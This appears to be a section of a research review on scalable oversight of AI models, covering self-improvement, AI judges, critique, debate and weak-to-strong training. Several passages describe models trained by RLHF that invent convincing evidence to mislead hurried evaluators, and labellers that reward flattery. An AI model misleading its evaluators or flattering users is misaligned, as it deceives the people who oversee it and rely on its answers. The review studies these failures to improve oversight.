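*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains self-improvement as sharpening, in which a model concentrates on good answers it could already produce. According to Song and colleagues, the paper scores each response by the probability the model gives it. It proves that training on selected samples is the best method if those samples cover the good responses well enough.

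*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a similar score, the logarithm of that probability. Putting it into the formula for the best policy in the previous section gives a simple rule:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. After one round it gives the right answer 56% of the time, and after two rounds 92%. The model improves without being told which answer is right, because its mistakes are spread over many answers and the right answer is the most common one.

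Now suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and two other wrong answers 10% of the time each. The same training lowers its accuracy to 25% and then to 11%. The model's confidence and consistency rise in both cases, so the developer could not tell from either measure which case applied.

Sharpening can still be very useful. A model that finds a correct proof in one attempt out of fifty is of little use to someone who can't check proofs. Raising that to forty out of fifty would change what people could do with it. But if nobody can check the proofs, nobody can tell whether training has made the model produce more correct proofs or more of the proofs it rates as most convincing.

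### Building hard labels from easier ones

A model can improve further if its training uses something besides its own scores. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the easy parts of a hard problem, then combined those answers into a label for the whole problem. For example, they made the label for a route through twelve connected rooms by joining the routes the model predicted through each room. The model trained on the combined label, then moved on to larger problems. This method resembles the amplification proposed in 2018.

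Models trained this way learned to solve much larger problems than they started with, including routes through up to 13 rooms and sums with up to 23 digits. On those two tasks, models improved little or not at all when trained on labels they wrote directly for whole problems. The combined labels also worked better than direct ones on more realistic tasks, such as writing short chains of computer commands.

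The new information came from the researchers, who supplied the rules for splitting problems and combining answers. Shin and colleagues found three ways for this to fail:

- Errors in the parts accumulate. A model that started out 99.4% accurate on single rooms reached 80.9% on larger grids, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.
- The combining rule may be wrong even when every part is right. Adding long numbers block by block fails when a digit carries from one block to the next. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, until the researchers filtered out those cases.
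- The labels may leave out some kinds of answer. In a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, accuracy was high overall. But it fell almost to zero on runs that crossed the join between two strings and were at least three symbols longer than any run within either string.

The clinic's double-booking flaw is like a digit that carries between blocks, because it appears only when two requests interact. Each part of the program may work correctly by itself. A labeller that approved the parts one by one and combined its verdicts would approve the program despite the flaw.

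### When labeller and policy share an origin

Anthropic's original paper set two conditions for AI supervision: the supervisor must keep pace with the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned. Using the policy as its own labeller largely meets the first, because the labeller improves whenever the policy does. But it makes the second circular, because the labeller shares any bad aim or false belief the starting model has.

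Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why shared failures matter when developers rely on several safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai note that RLAIF can use a labeller and a policy trained from the same starting model. Their analysis is conceptual rather than experimental.

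Suppose the policy puts a timing flaw in 10% of its programs and a single labeller overlooks 10% of timing flaws. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of programs are both flawed and approved. If both failures come from the same misunderstanding in the model that the policy and labeller both started from, the labeller overlooks exactly the flaws the policy introduces. It then approves all the flawed programs, which are 10% of the total.

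A labeller can share the policy's bad habits as well as its mistaken beliefs. Suppose the starting model has learned that people like to hear that they are right. As a policy it writes flattering answers, and as a labeller it gives them high scores, so training makes it flatter people more. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be self-consistent, and describe self-improvement as making a model's behaviour agree with its own evaluations of it. Developers can often do this without knowing the right answers, which is much of its appeal. But a model that flatters people and scores flattery highly is already consistent in this sense, so training for consistency need not reduce the flattery.

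Pres and colleagues recognize that consistency alone can have trivial solutions, and they generally want to combine it with training on correct data or external rewards. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which training for consistency increased flattery in models built to study it. That experiment did not test RLAIF, so it remains uncertain how often AI labels have this effect.

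Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model whose judgement improves with each round might also become safer, because later versions could catch problems that earlier ones missed, but they had not yet evaluated safety. Their model's training began with scoring examples based on human rankings, which linked its judgement to that of humans. The later rounds added no new human rankings, so nothing in the training data would have corrected the model's standards if they had drifted.

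Starting the labeller and the policy from the same model does no harm if that model is sound, and it may help, since the labeller can interpret the kind of answer the policy writes. But the scores rise whether or not the model is sound. Using a labeller from another company makes some shared failures less likely, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Dung and Mai therefore argue that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses is often more useful than one that is more reliable but fails in the same cases as the other safeguards. The clinic's script that tests for double bookings could be such a safeguard. It would miss nearly every other kind of bug, but the tidiness of the code would not affect its result.

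## Can an AI judge grade answers that people cannot check?

AI judges can correctly grade some answers that people in a hurry misgrade. They are most accurate on questions they could have answered themselves, or when they have a correct answer to compare against. Their accuracy is unknown on work for which nobody has a correct verdict, because there is nothing to check their verdicts against.

The ground truth for testing a judge can come from a hidden test, such as the clinic's double-booking script. In mathematics, it can come from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can also come from a panel of experts who spend hours on an answer that ordinary raters see for a few minutes. Or the developer can run both booking programs for a year and count the patients who turn up for the same slot.

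All of these sources have limits. The script tests only for the flaw its author had in mind. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one people needed. Experts disagree with one another, and a year is too long to wait for a training label.

### How often people approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit.

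In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The ground truth came from hidden tests, on average 34 per problem. In both tasks, evaluators earned more when they were right.

Wen and colleagues trained two policies for the reading task, one using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest hidden tests. This was close to how the students checked programs, since in a pilot the students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

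| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

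Evaluators approved more of the trained policies' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the reading task, the starting model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained policies argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

The flawed programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This was part of why they misled the students, unlike the clinic's program, which misleads people by looking tidy. Because the students couldn't follow the logic, they relied on a handful of their own tests, and the flawed programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's and still made more mistakes.

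The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

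But their objection is to the training, and the evaluators did badly even before RLHF. They misjudged 31% of the starting models' programs and more than 40% of the reading answers, where guessing would have misjudged half. A perfect AI judge would have disagreed with them just as often, so their verdicts could not have been used to measure an AI judge's accuracy. People with more time had settled the correct reading answers, so this limit applies to hurried people, but they supply most preference labels.

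### Scoring judges with automatic checks

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without using human opinion. They took hard questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. An automatic check marked the answers, and a second model helped remove those that had failed only because of their format. They kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style revealed little about which was correct.

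Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If its two verdicts differed, the researchers counted the pair as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the lower score as no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, even though GPT-4o failed on nearly half of the pairs, because a judge that tossed a fresh coin for each order would pick the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs.

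Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 81%, the best result in the paper. Developers have released much stronger models since, so current judges can probably do better than 81%.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 83% to 100% on programs, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. A judge can work out whether a program handles a case correctly, but thinking longer doesn't supply a fact it never learned. Song and colleagues found the same thing when models checked their own answers to trivia questions.

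Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions themselves, to see whether judging was easier.

| Model | All: solves | All: judges | Programs: solves | Programs: judges | Mathematics: solves | Mathematics: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 74% | 60% | 59% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 88% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 57% | 67% | 50% | 63% | 70% |
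| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 64% | 26% | 38% | 64% |

Overall, three of the four models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming, where every model wrote a correct program more often than it recognized one. The rule about both orders accounts for some of that difference, since a judge has two chances to be wrong and a solver has only one. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a model that can write a correct program can also recognize one.

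One result is more encouraging for the oversight claim. A reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the correct answer in 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% it would have scored by guessing. GPT-4o scored 57%, even though it had written all the answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers can train a specialized judge from a weak model to assess a stronger one. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, because it scores each answer separately and so cannot contradict itself when the order changes.

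The judge's score also depended on which model wrote the answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them instead, its own score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. Tan and colleagues had expected a model to have trouble telling its own correct answers from its incorrect ones on questions it only sometimes gets right. Any developer who uses the policy to label its own answers is in this situation.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

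The link between answering and judging is even clearer in finance. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts. The professionals then graded six models' answers against the reference answers, marking an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers added some mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, bringing the total to 1,200 graded answers, and left out the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

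They measured each AI judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In one test, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each question, then used it as a reference for choosing between two other answers. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest.

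Agreement on the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong recovered considerably when the judge received an expert's answer to them. These questions are presumably harder, which could make any grader do worse, but the recovery suggests that the judge mainly lacked the right answer. Every judge did better with an expert's reference answer, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with one than the much larger GPT-4o did without one.

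Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference answer on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Agreement was 0.69 when the reference was an expert's answer, 0.61 when it was a GPT-4o answer that experts had confirmed, and 0.46 when there was no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the reference was an expert's answer altered to be wrong. The difference between the two kinds of correct reference is within the margin of error, so a model can write the reference if someone competent verifies it.

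Skipping that step is risky. MT-Bench gives its judges answers written by GPT-4, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them, 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning. The benchmark's human standard is also weaker than its description suggests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls its 58 labellers "expert-level", but most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowdworkers.

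Reference answers make labelling cheaper. After an expert works on a question for an hour, an AI judge can grade thousands of other answers by checking whether they match the expert's. This strongly supports the claim that AI feedback can produce many labels cheaply, but it doesn't help with questions that no expert can answer, because the expert has to decide what is correct first.

### What the judge has to see

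A capable judge can also miss an error because it lacks the material that would reveal it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

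The researchers tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They used claims that people had already checked against sources and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source, while the worst scored 0.775 with it, so paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source.

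Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they found with the whole text. A correct reference answer was not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single answer, as it had in finance, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had produced. Many different summaries of an article can be good, so a judge that sees one of them may mistake a harmless difference for an error.

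Kumar and colleagues then had a model revise its work using the judge's comments. On a test of following instructions, the model initially satisfied 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it satisfied 70%. It satisfied 87% when told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when given an exact list of the requirements it had missed. Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary information can therefore be worse than no feedback.

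The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and their theory did not predict the sizes of these effects well. They wrote down 83 testable predictions beforehand, and 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical target. But the advantage of seeing the source is large and easy to explain. A judge that sees only the code of the clinic's program also lacks information it may need. Whether two simultaneous requests can take the same slot may depend on how the database handles them, and even a very intelligent judge can't work that out from code that doesn't mention it.

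Developers can act on this, because they often have the source and can pass it to the judge. Doing so won't help with a new scientific claim, because no document contains the answer yet.

### Judges against specialists

In some fields, AI judges already grade about as well as trained people. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, compared AI judges with three legal experts on 50 answers. For each expert, a statistical test checked whether the AI agreed with the other two about as well as that expert did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both passed for two of the three experts. The experts were a reasonably firm standard, since the correlation between any two experts' scores was between 0.66 and 0.75. Fifty answers is a small sample, but the method is sound because it takes into account how much experts disagree with each other instead of requiring the AI to match them perfectly.

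More recent judges have also done well. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, used Qwen3-32B as its judge. On 300 answers, the judge agreed with human annotators 92.67% of the time and with GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time, although agreement between models is weaker evidence because they share errors.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports that the systems' overall accuracy was 47.3% when graded by an AI judge and 46.8% when graded by a fixed set of scoring rules. The researchers also had two other judges mark the same 16,800 answers and found no significant sign that their main judge, a Qwen model, favoured other Qwen models. Self-preference is therefore not inevitable. However, the close match in overall accuracy does not show that the judge graded individual answers correctly,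 because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out in the total. Among 1,000 answers, the judge could reach the same total by wrongly passing five, or by wrongly passing 105 and wrongly failing 100.

Both studies concern answers that people or rules could check. The AMA-Bench annotators had a reference answer for every question. So the results show that an AI judge can take over checking from people who know how to do it, which saves a lot of expert time.

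Fewer studies compare AI judges directly with lay raters on hard tasks, but current AI judges are probably often more accurate. The students in the programming experiment misjudged 31% of programs after ten minutes with each, while o3-mini picked the correct program in all 42 of JudgeBench's coding pairs. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the problems were different and choosing between two programs is easier than judging one alone.

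AI judges have done worse elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An AI judge's marks diverged substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber. Developers have since replaced those models, but the contrast with the law exams shows that results in one part of a field need not carry over to another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) likewise found, across 20 datasets, that AI judges were reliable on some tasks, such as checking whether an answer follows instructions, but that their agreement with people varied widely and depended partly on how expert those people were.

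A panel of experts is itself hard to use as a standard when a question has no single right answer. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business professionals write 413 questions based on cases they had handled, then grade the answers of six leading models. The work took more than 4,000 hours, or about ten hours per question. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met the passing standard on 56.9% of questions. Expert-written answers to a subset of 33 questions met it 92.4% of the time. Arnal and colleagues, who work for the company Sovrano AI, also report that automatic measures fell short of expert evaluation.

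Yet two experts ranking the same six answers often disagreed. Their rank correlation was 0.34, which means they put about two-thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order, compared with half by chance. Their differences mostly average out over many questions, and 100 questions were enough to rank the models with confidence. But a training label concerns a single pair. If an AI judge disagrees with one expert about that pair, the developer can't tell whether the judge is wrong or a second expert would have disagreed too.

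More experts per pair would help, but at ten hours a question few developers could afford them. An AI judge is cheaper, but Dorner and colleagues proved that if it is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can replace at most half of the expert verdicts needed to estimate that model's score.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

When an automatic check exists, developers can use it to supervise training. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true measure of correctness instead of the flawed rewards. Those policies became more correct, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A developer with 34 good tests for every programming problem can train on the tests and has little need for an AI judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes Math-Shepherd, a model that checks each step of a solution without human annotations and helped raise another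 model's score on school mathematics to 84.1%. The researchers could confirm this result because the problems have known answers.

Tasks with checkable answers matter for supervision mainly as stand-ins for tasks whose answers people cannot check. Using them this way assumes that success on the first kind carries over to the second, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Tan and colleagues could build a pair of answers only when GPT-4o had produced at least one correct answer, so they left out every question on which GPT-4o always failed. Those questions are the most like work at the limit of what a model can do. When every answer is wrong, the judge has to recognize that none is correct, and their test can't measure this because every pair includes a correct answer.

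Reward models may also score higher on tests that resemble their training data. Leading models reached as much as 97% on the mathematics and coding parts of RewardBench, an older test, but only 64% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues think the RewardBench score is so high because developers often train reward models on the same data. If accuracy drops this much between two sets of checkable problems, developers should be cautious about assuming it will hold on new kinds of problems.

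Tan and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues both found that AI judges are most reliable on questions they can answer correctly. A judge's wrong answer is the best warning sign found so far that its verdict may not be trustworthy. But developers can use this sign only when someone can check the judge's own answer, so it is missing on questions that people cannot check, where it is most needed.

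Finally, nearly all of these tests use answers that didn't come from a model trained on the judge's verdicts, so they don't measure how many more flawed answers the judge might approve from such a model.

None of this shows that judges fail on work that people cannot check. If a judge stayed accurate on increasingly hard tasks while unaided people came to do no better than guessing, that would be a good reason to expect it to stay accurate on slightly harder ones. The test would be more convincing if the developer also trained a policy on the judge's labels and used a hidden check only to measure the result.

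For the clinic, an engineer could run this test on programs with several kinds of planted timing flaw. If the judge passed, the engineer would have some reason to trust it on programs too long to review, but less reason to trust it on flaws unlike the planted ones.

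## Do critique, debate and weak-to-strong training supply oversight that plain AI labels lack?

Critique, debate and weak-to-strong training supply some of the oversight that plain AI labels lack. A weaker judge can label an answer much more accurately with a critique from a capable model, as long as the judge checks the critique's claims. Full debates have added little further accuracy. Training a strong model on a weak model's labels has worked well on small models, but a trial on a production model showed no clear gain.

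Critique and debate add to plain AI labels by giving the supervisor more information, and weak-to-strong training does so by drawing on capabilities the stronger model already has. Experiments on these methods also test more directly than most RLAIF experiments whether AI feedback can supervise tasks that humans cannot judge. Researchers choose a supervisor weaker than the model it supervises, withhold the correct answers from it, and use those answers only to score the results.

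### People with an unreliable assistant

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such experiments called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that neither non-specialists nor the model can do reliably alone. The non-specialists try it with the model's help, and the researchers check the results against the specialists' answers. The non-specialists are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that specialists can still check their work.

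Bowman and colleagues ran an early oversight experiment in 2022. Participants answered questions from MMLU and questions about long passages that they had limited time to read. They could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. With its help they did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues called this kind of chat a trivial baseline, and concluded only that researchers could usefully study oversight with existing models.

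The result may have come from many participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, rather than from people catching the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of some four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5% on average. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the participant knows and on the ones they don't. If the participant copies the model only when they don't know the answer, they score 72%, higher than either alone, without finding any errors in the model's answers. This advantage over the model disappears if the model correctly answers every question the participant knows. The example doesn't explain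 the gain on the reading questions, where people and models may have had different strengths.

Recchia and colleagues then tried questions on which participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its answer.

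Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before the chat. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers found that in 40 of the 72 conversations where someone overcame a wrong answer, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. A more capable model may not contradict itself, and then people couldn't use contradictions to spot its wrong answers.

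### Critique

In a chat, the person has to think of what to ask, whereas a critique points them to possible flaws. A receptionist would not find the clinic's double-booking flaw by reading several thousand lines of code. But if a critic claims that two requests sent two milliseconds apart will get the same slot, the receptionist can ask someone to send both requests and count the confirmations.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to model-written code. But critics can also invent problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

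Problems that a critic invents matter a great deal when most answers are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed, and a critic names the real flaw in 80 of them but also an imaginary flaw in 180 of the 900 good ones. A judge who believes every critique rejects 260 programs, 180 of which work, while one who tests each claim rejects only the 80 whose flaws the critic found. The critiques are the same in both cases, so their usefulness depends on whether the judge can test them and does so.

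Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticize. Better models therefore make critique more effective only if their skill at criticizing grows faster than the difficulty of criticizing their answers.

Testing claims doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

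The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without AI help scored 73%, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that finding support for any claim in the argument made people more confident in its conclusion. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. The list was a weak critique, however. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert, and it contained no statement that the answer was wrong.

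The finding applies to people who spot-check AI labels. Someone who sees the labeller's verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it. Developers can reduce this risk at no cost by hiding the verdict until the person has reached their own.

### Debate and hidden evidence

In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model. Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about how much the second model helps.

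In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about a passage the judge could not read. Judges reached the right answer more often after debate than after consultancy. In consultancy, a more capable model made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weak language models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate helped less or not at all.

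Part of the difference arises because a judge who can't see the passage learns facts from a debater who quotes it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from delivering evidence rather than from checking an argument. A developer who has the passage could give it to the judge directly.

The comparison with consultancy can also overstate debate's advantage. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%. A real model that is right on 90% of questions would usually argue for the right answer, and a judge who always agreed with it would score 90%. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed this harder comparison, called "open consultancy", in which the model chooses which answer to defend.

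Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage for debate over open consultancy. Judges did better after a debate when the model was wrong, but worse when it was right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues ran the comparison most relevant to RLAIF. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model wrote an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the full problem and answer, but not the hidden tests or correct grid used to check the answer.

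The researchers varied what else the judge received. A judge given only the answer did roughly what an AI labeller does in RLAIF. In open consultancy, the judge also read the author's defence of the answer. In a debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic. The critic first decided whether it agreed with the answer, and then the critic and the author argued their positions over two rounds. Neither had to argue against its own assessment, so the critic could support a good answer.

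Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a judge that passes every answer looks good whenever most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. It starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict, here for "wrong":

F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + wrong answers passed + correct answers rejected)

The score for "correct" works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, so a judge loses points for ignoring the rarer kind of answer. If 70 of 100 programs work, a judge that passes all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that passes 60 of the working programs and rejects 20 of the 30 broken ones is 80% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.76.

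The table gives the gain from debate over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 out of 100. The last two columns, based on a review of the judges' written reasoning, show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
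| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the last two, the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points, but not one as large as the first three judges' gains. Giving the Qwen judges two independent authors, each defending its own answer, with no critic did not have the same effect. The larger judge improved by a statistically insignificant two points, and the smaller one got worse.

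Debate helped where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was with the answer alone. It failed where the two were about equally good, so the critic had nothing to add. The successful judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check, while the judges in the two failures often only summarized what each side had said. All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap did not predict where debate would help.

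Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough alone. Two of the successes were also on puzzles that the judges could rarely solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them and its debater solved 62.5%, a much wider gap than in any of the coding pairs.

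In the three successes, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a policy rewarded for flawed programs learns to write more of them.

A critic did not always make verdicts stricter than those of a judge that saw only the answer, though. Without a critique, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions. With one, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by about 9 points for wrong ones.

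### How much the judge contributes

In this experiment, a judge that saw only the critic's opening position did as well as one that saw the whole debate, including rebuttals. The two gave the same verdict on 94–99% of answers, so a single critique is a cheaper way to get nearly the same labels.

For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt and a stronger judge. The figures are again macro-F1 out of 100.

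| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Answer and author's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and to work through an example before deciding. These instructions backfired with the smaller judge. The researchers read some of its mistaken verdicts and found that it had invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and used them to reject correct answers. Removing the instructions halved the gain from debate, to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

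Replacing the judge with the 122B model, which also wrote the answers and critiques, cut the gain further, to 3.3 points. A developer who has a stronger judge can therefore get most of the benefit by using it. The developer of a frontier model may have no stronger judge, and this column then describes their position fairly well. In this column, adding a critique still improved on the answer alone by 4.6 points.

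The scores in the one-critique row barely change with the judge. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critique was within three points of the critic's own, because the weak judge was largely adopting the strong critic's verdict. A developer could therefore get nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly, which is ordinary RLAIF with a strong labeller.

A weak judge is worth keeping because a developer may trust it more, and it is supposed to notice when the critic's objections are false. But nobody had trained these critics to mislead, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of bad answers, seldom made-up objections. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can make use of an honest critic, but not how it would respond to a dishonest one.

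Rebuttals might matter more in that case, because the author could expose a false objection. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling with models as they are, and leave open whether rebuttals would help in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train models to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judges became more accurate.

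### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training leaves the weak supervisor's labels unchanged and relies on the strong model to make good use of them. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models were sometimes more accurate than those labels.

This is possible because the strong model already has much of the knowledge relevant to the task, and the labels mainly indicate which part of it to use. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, the strong model may learn the real distinction instead, because the mistakes don't form a pattern that is easy to learn. But it can also learn a systematic error, which does form such a pattern.

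Researchers measure success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

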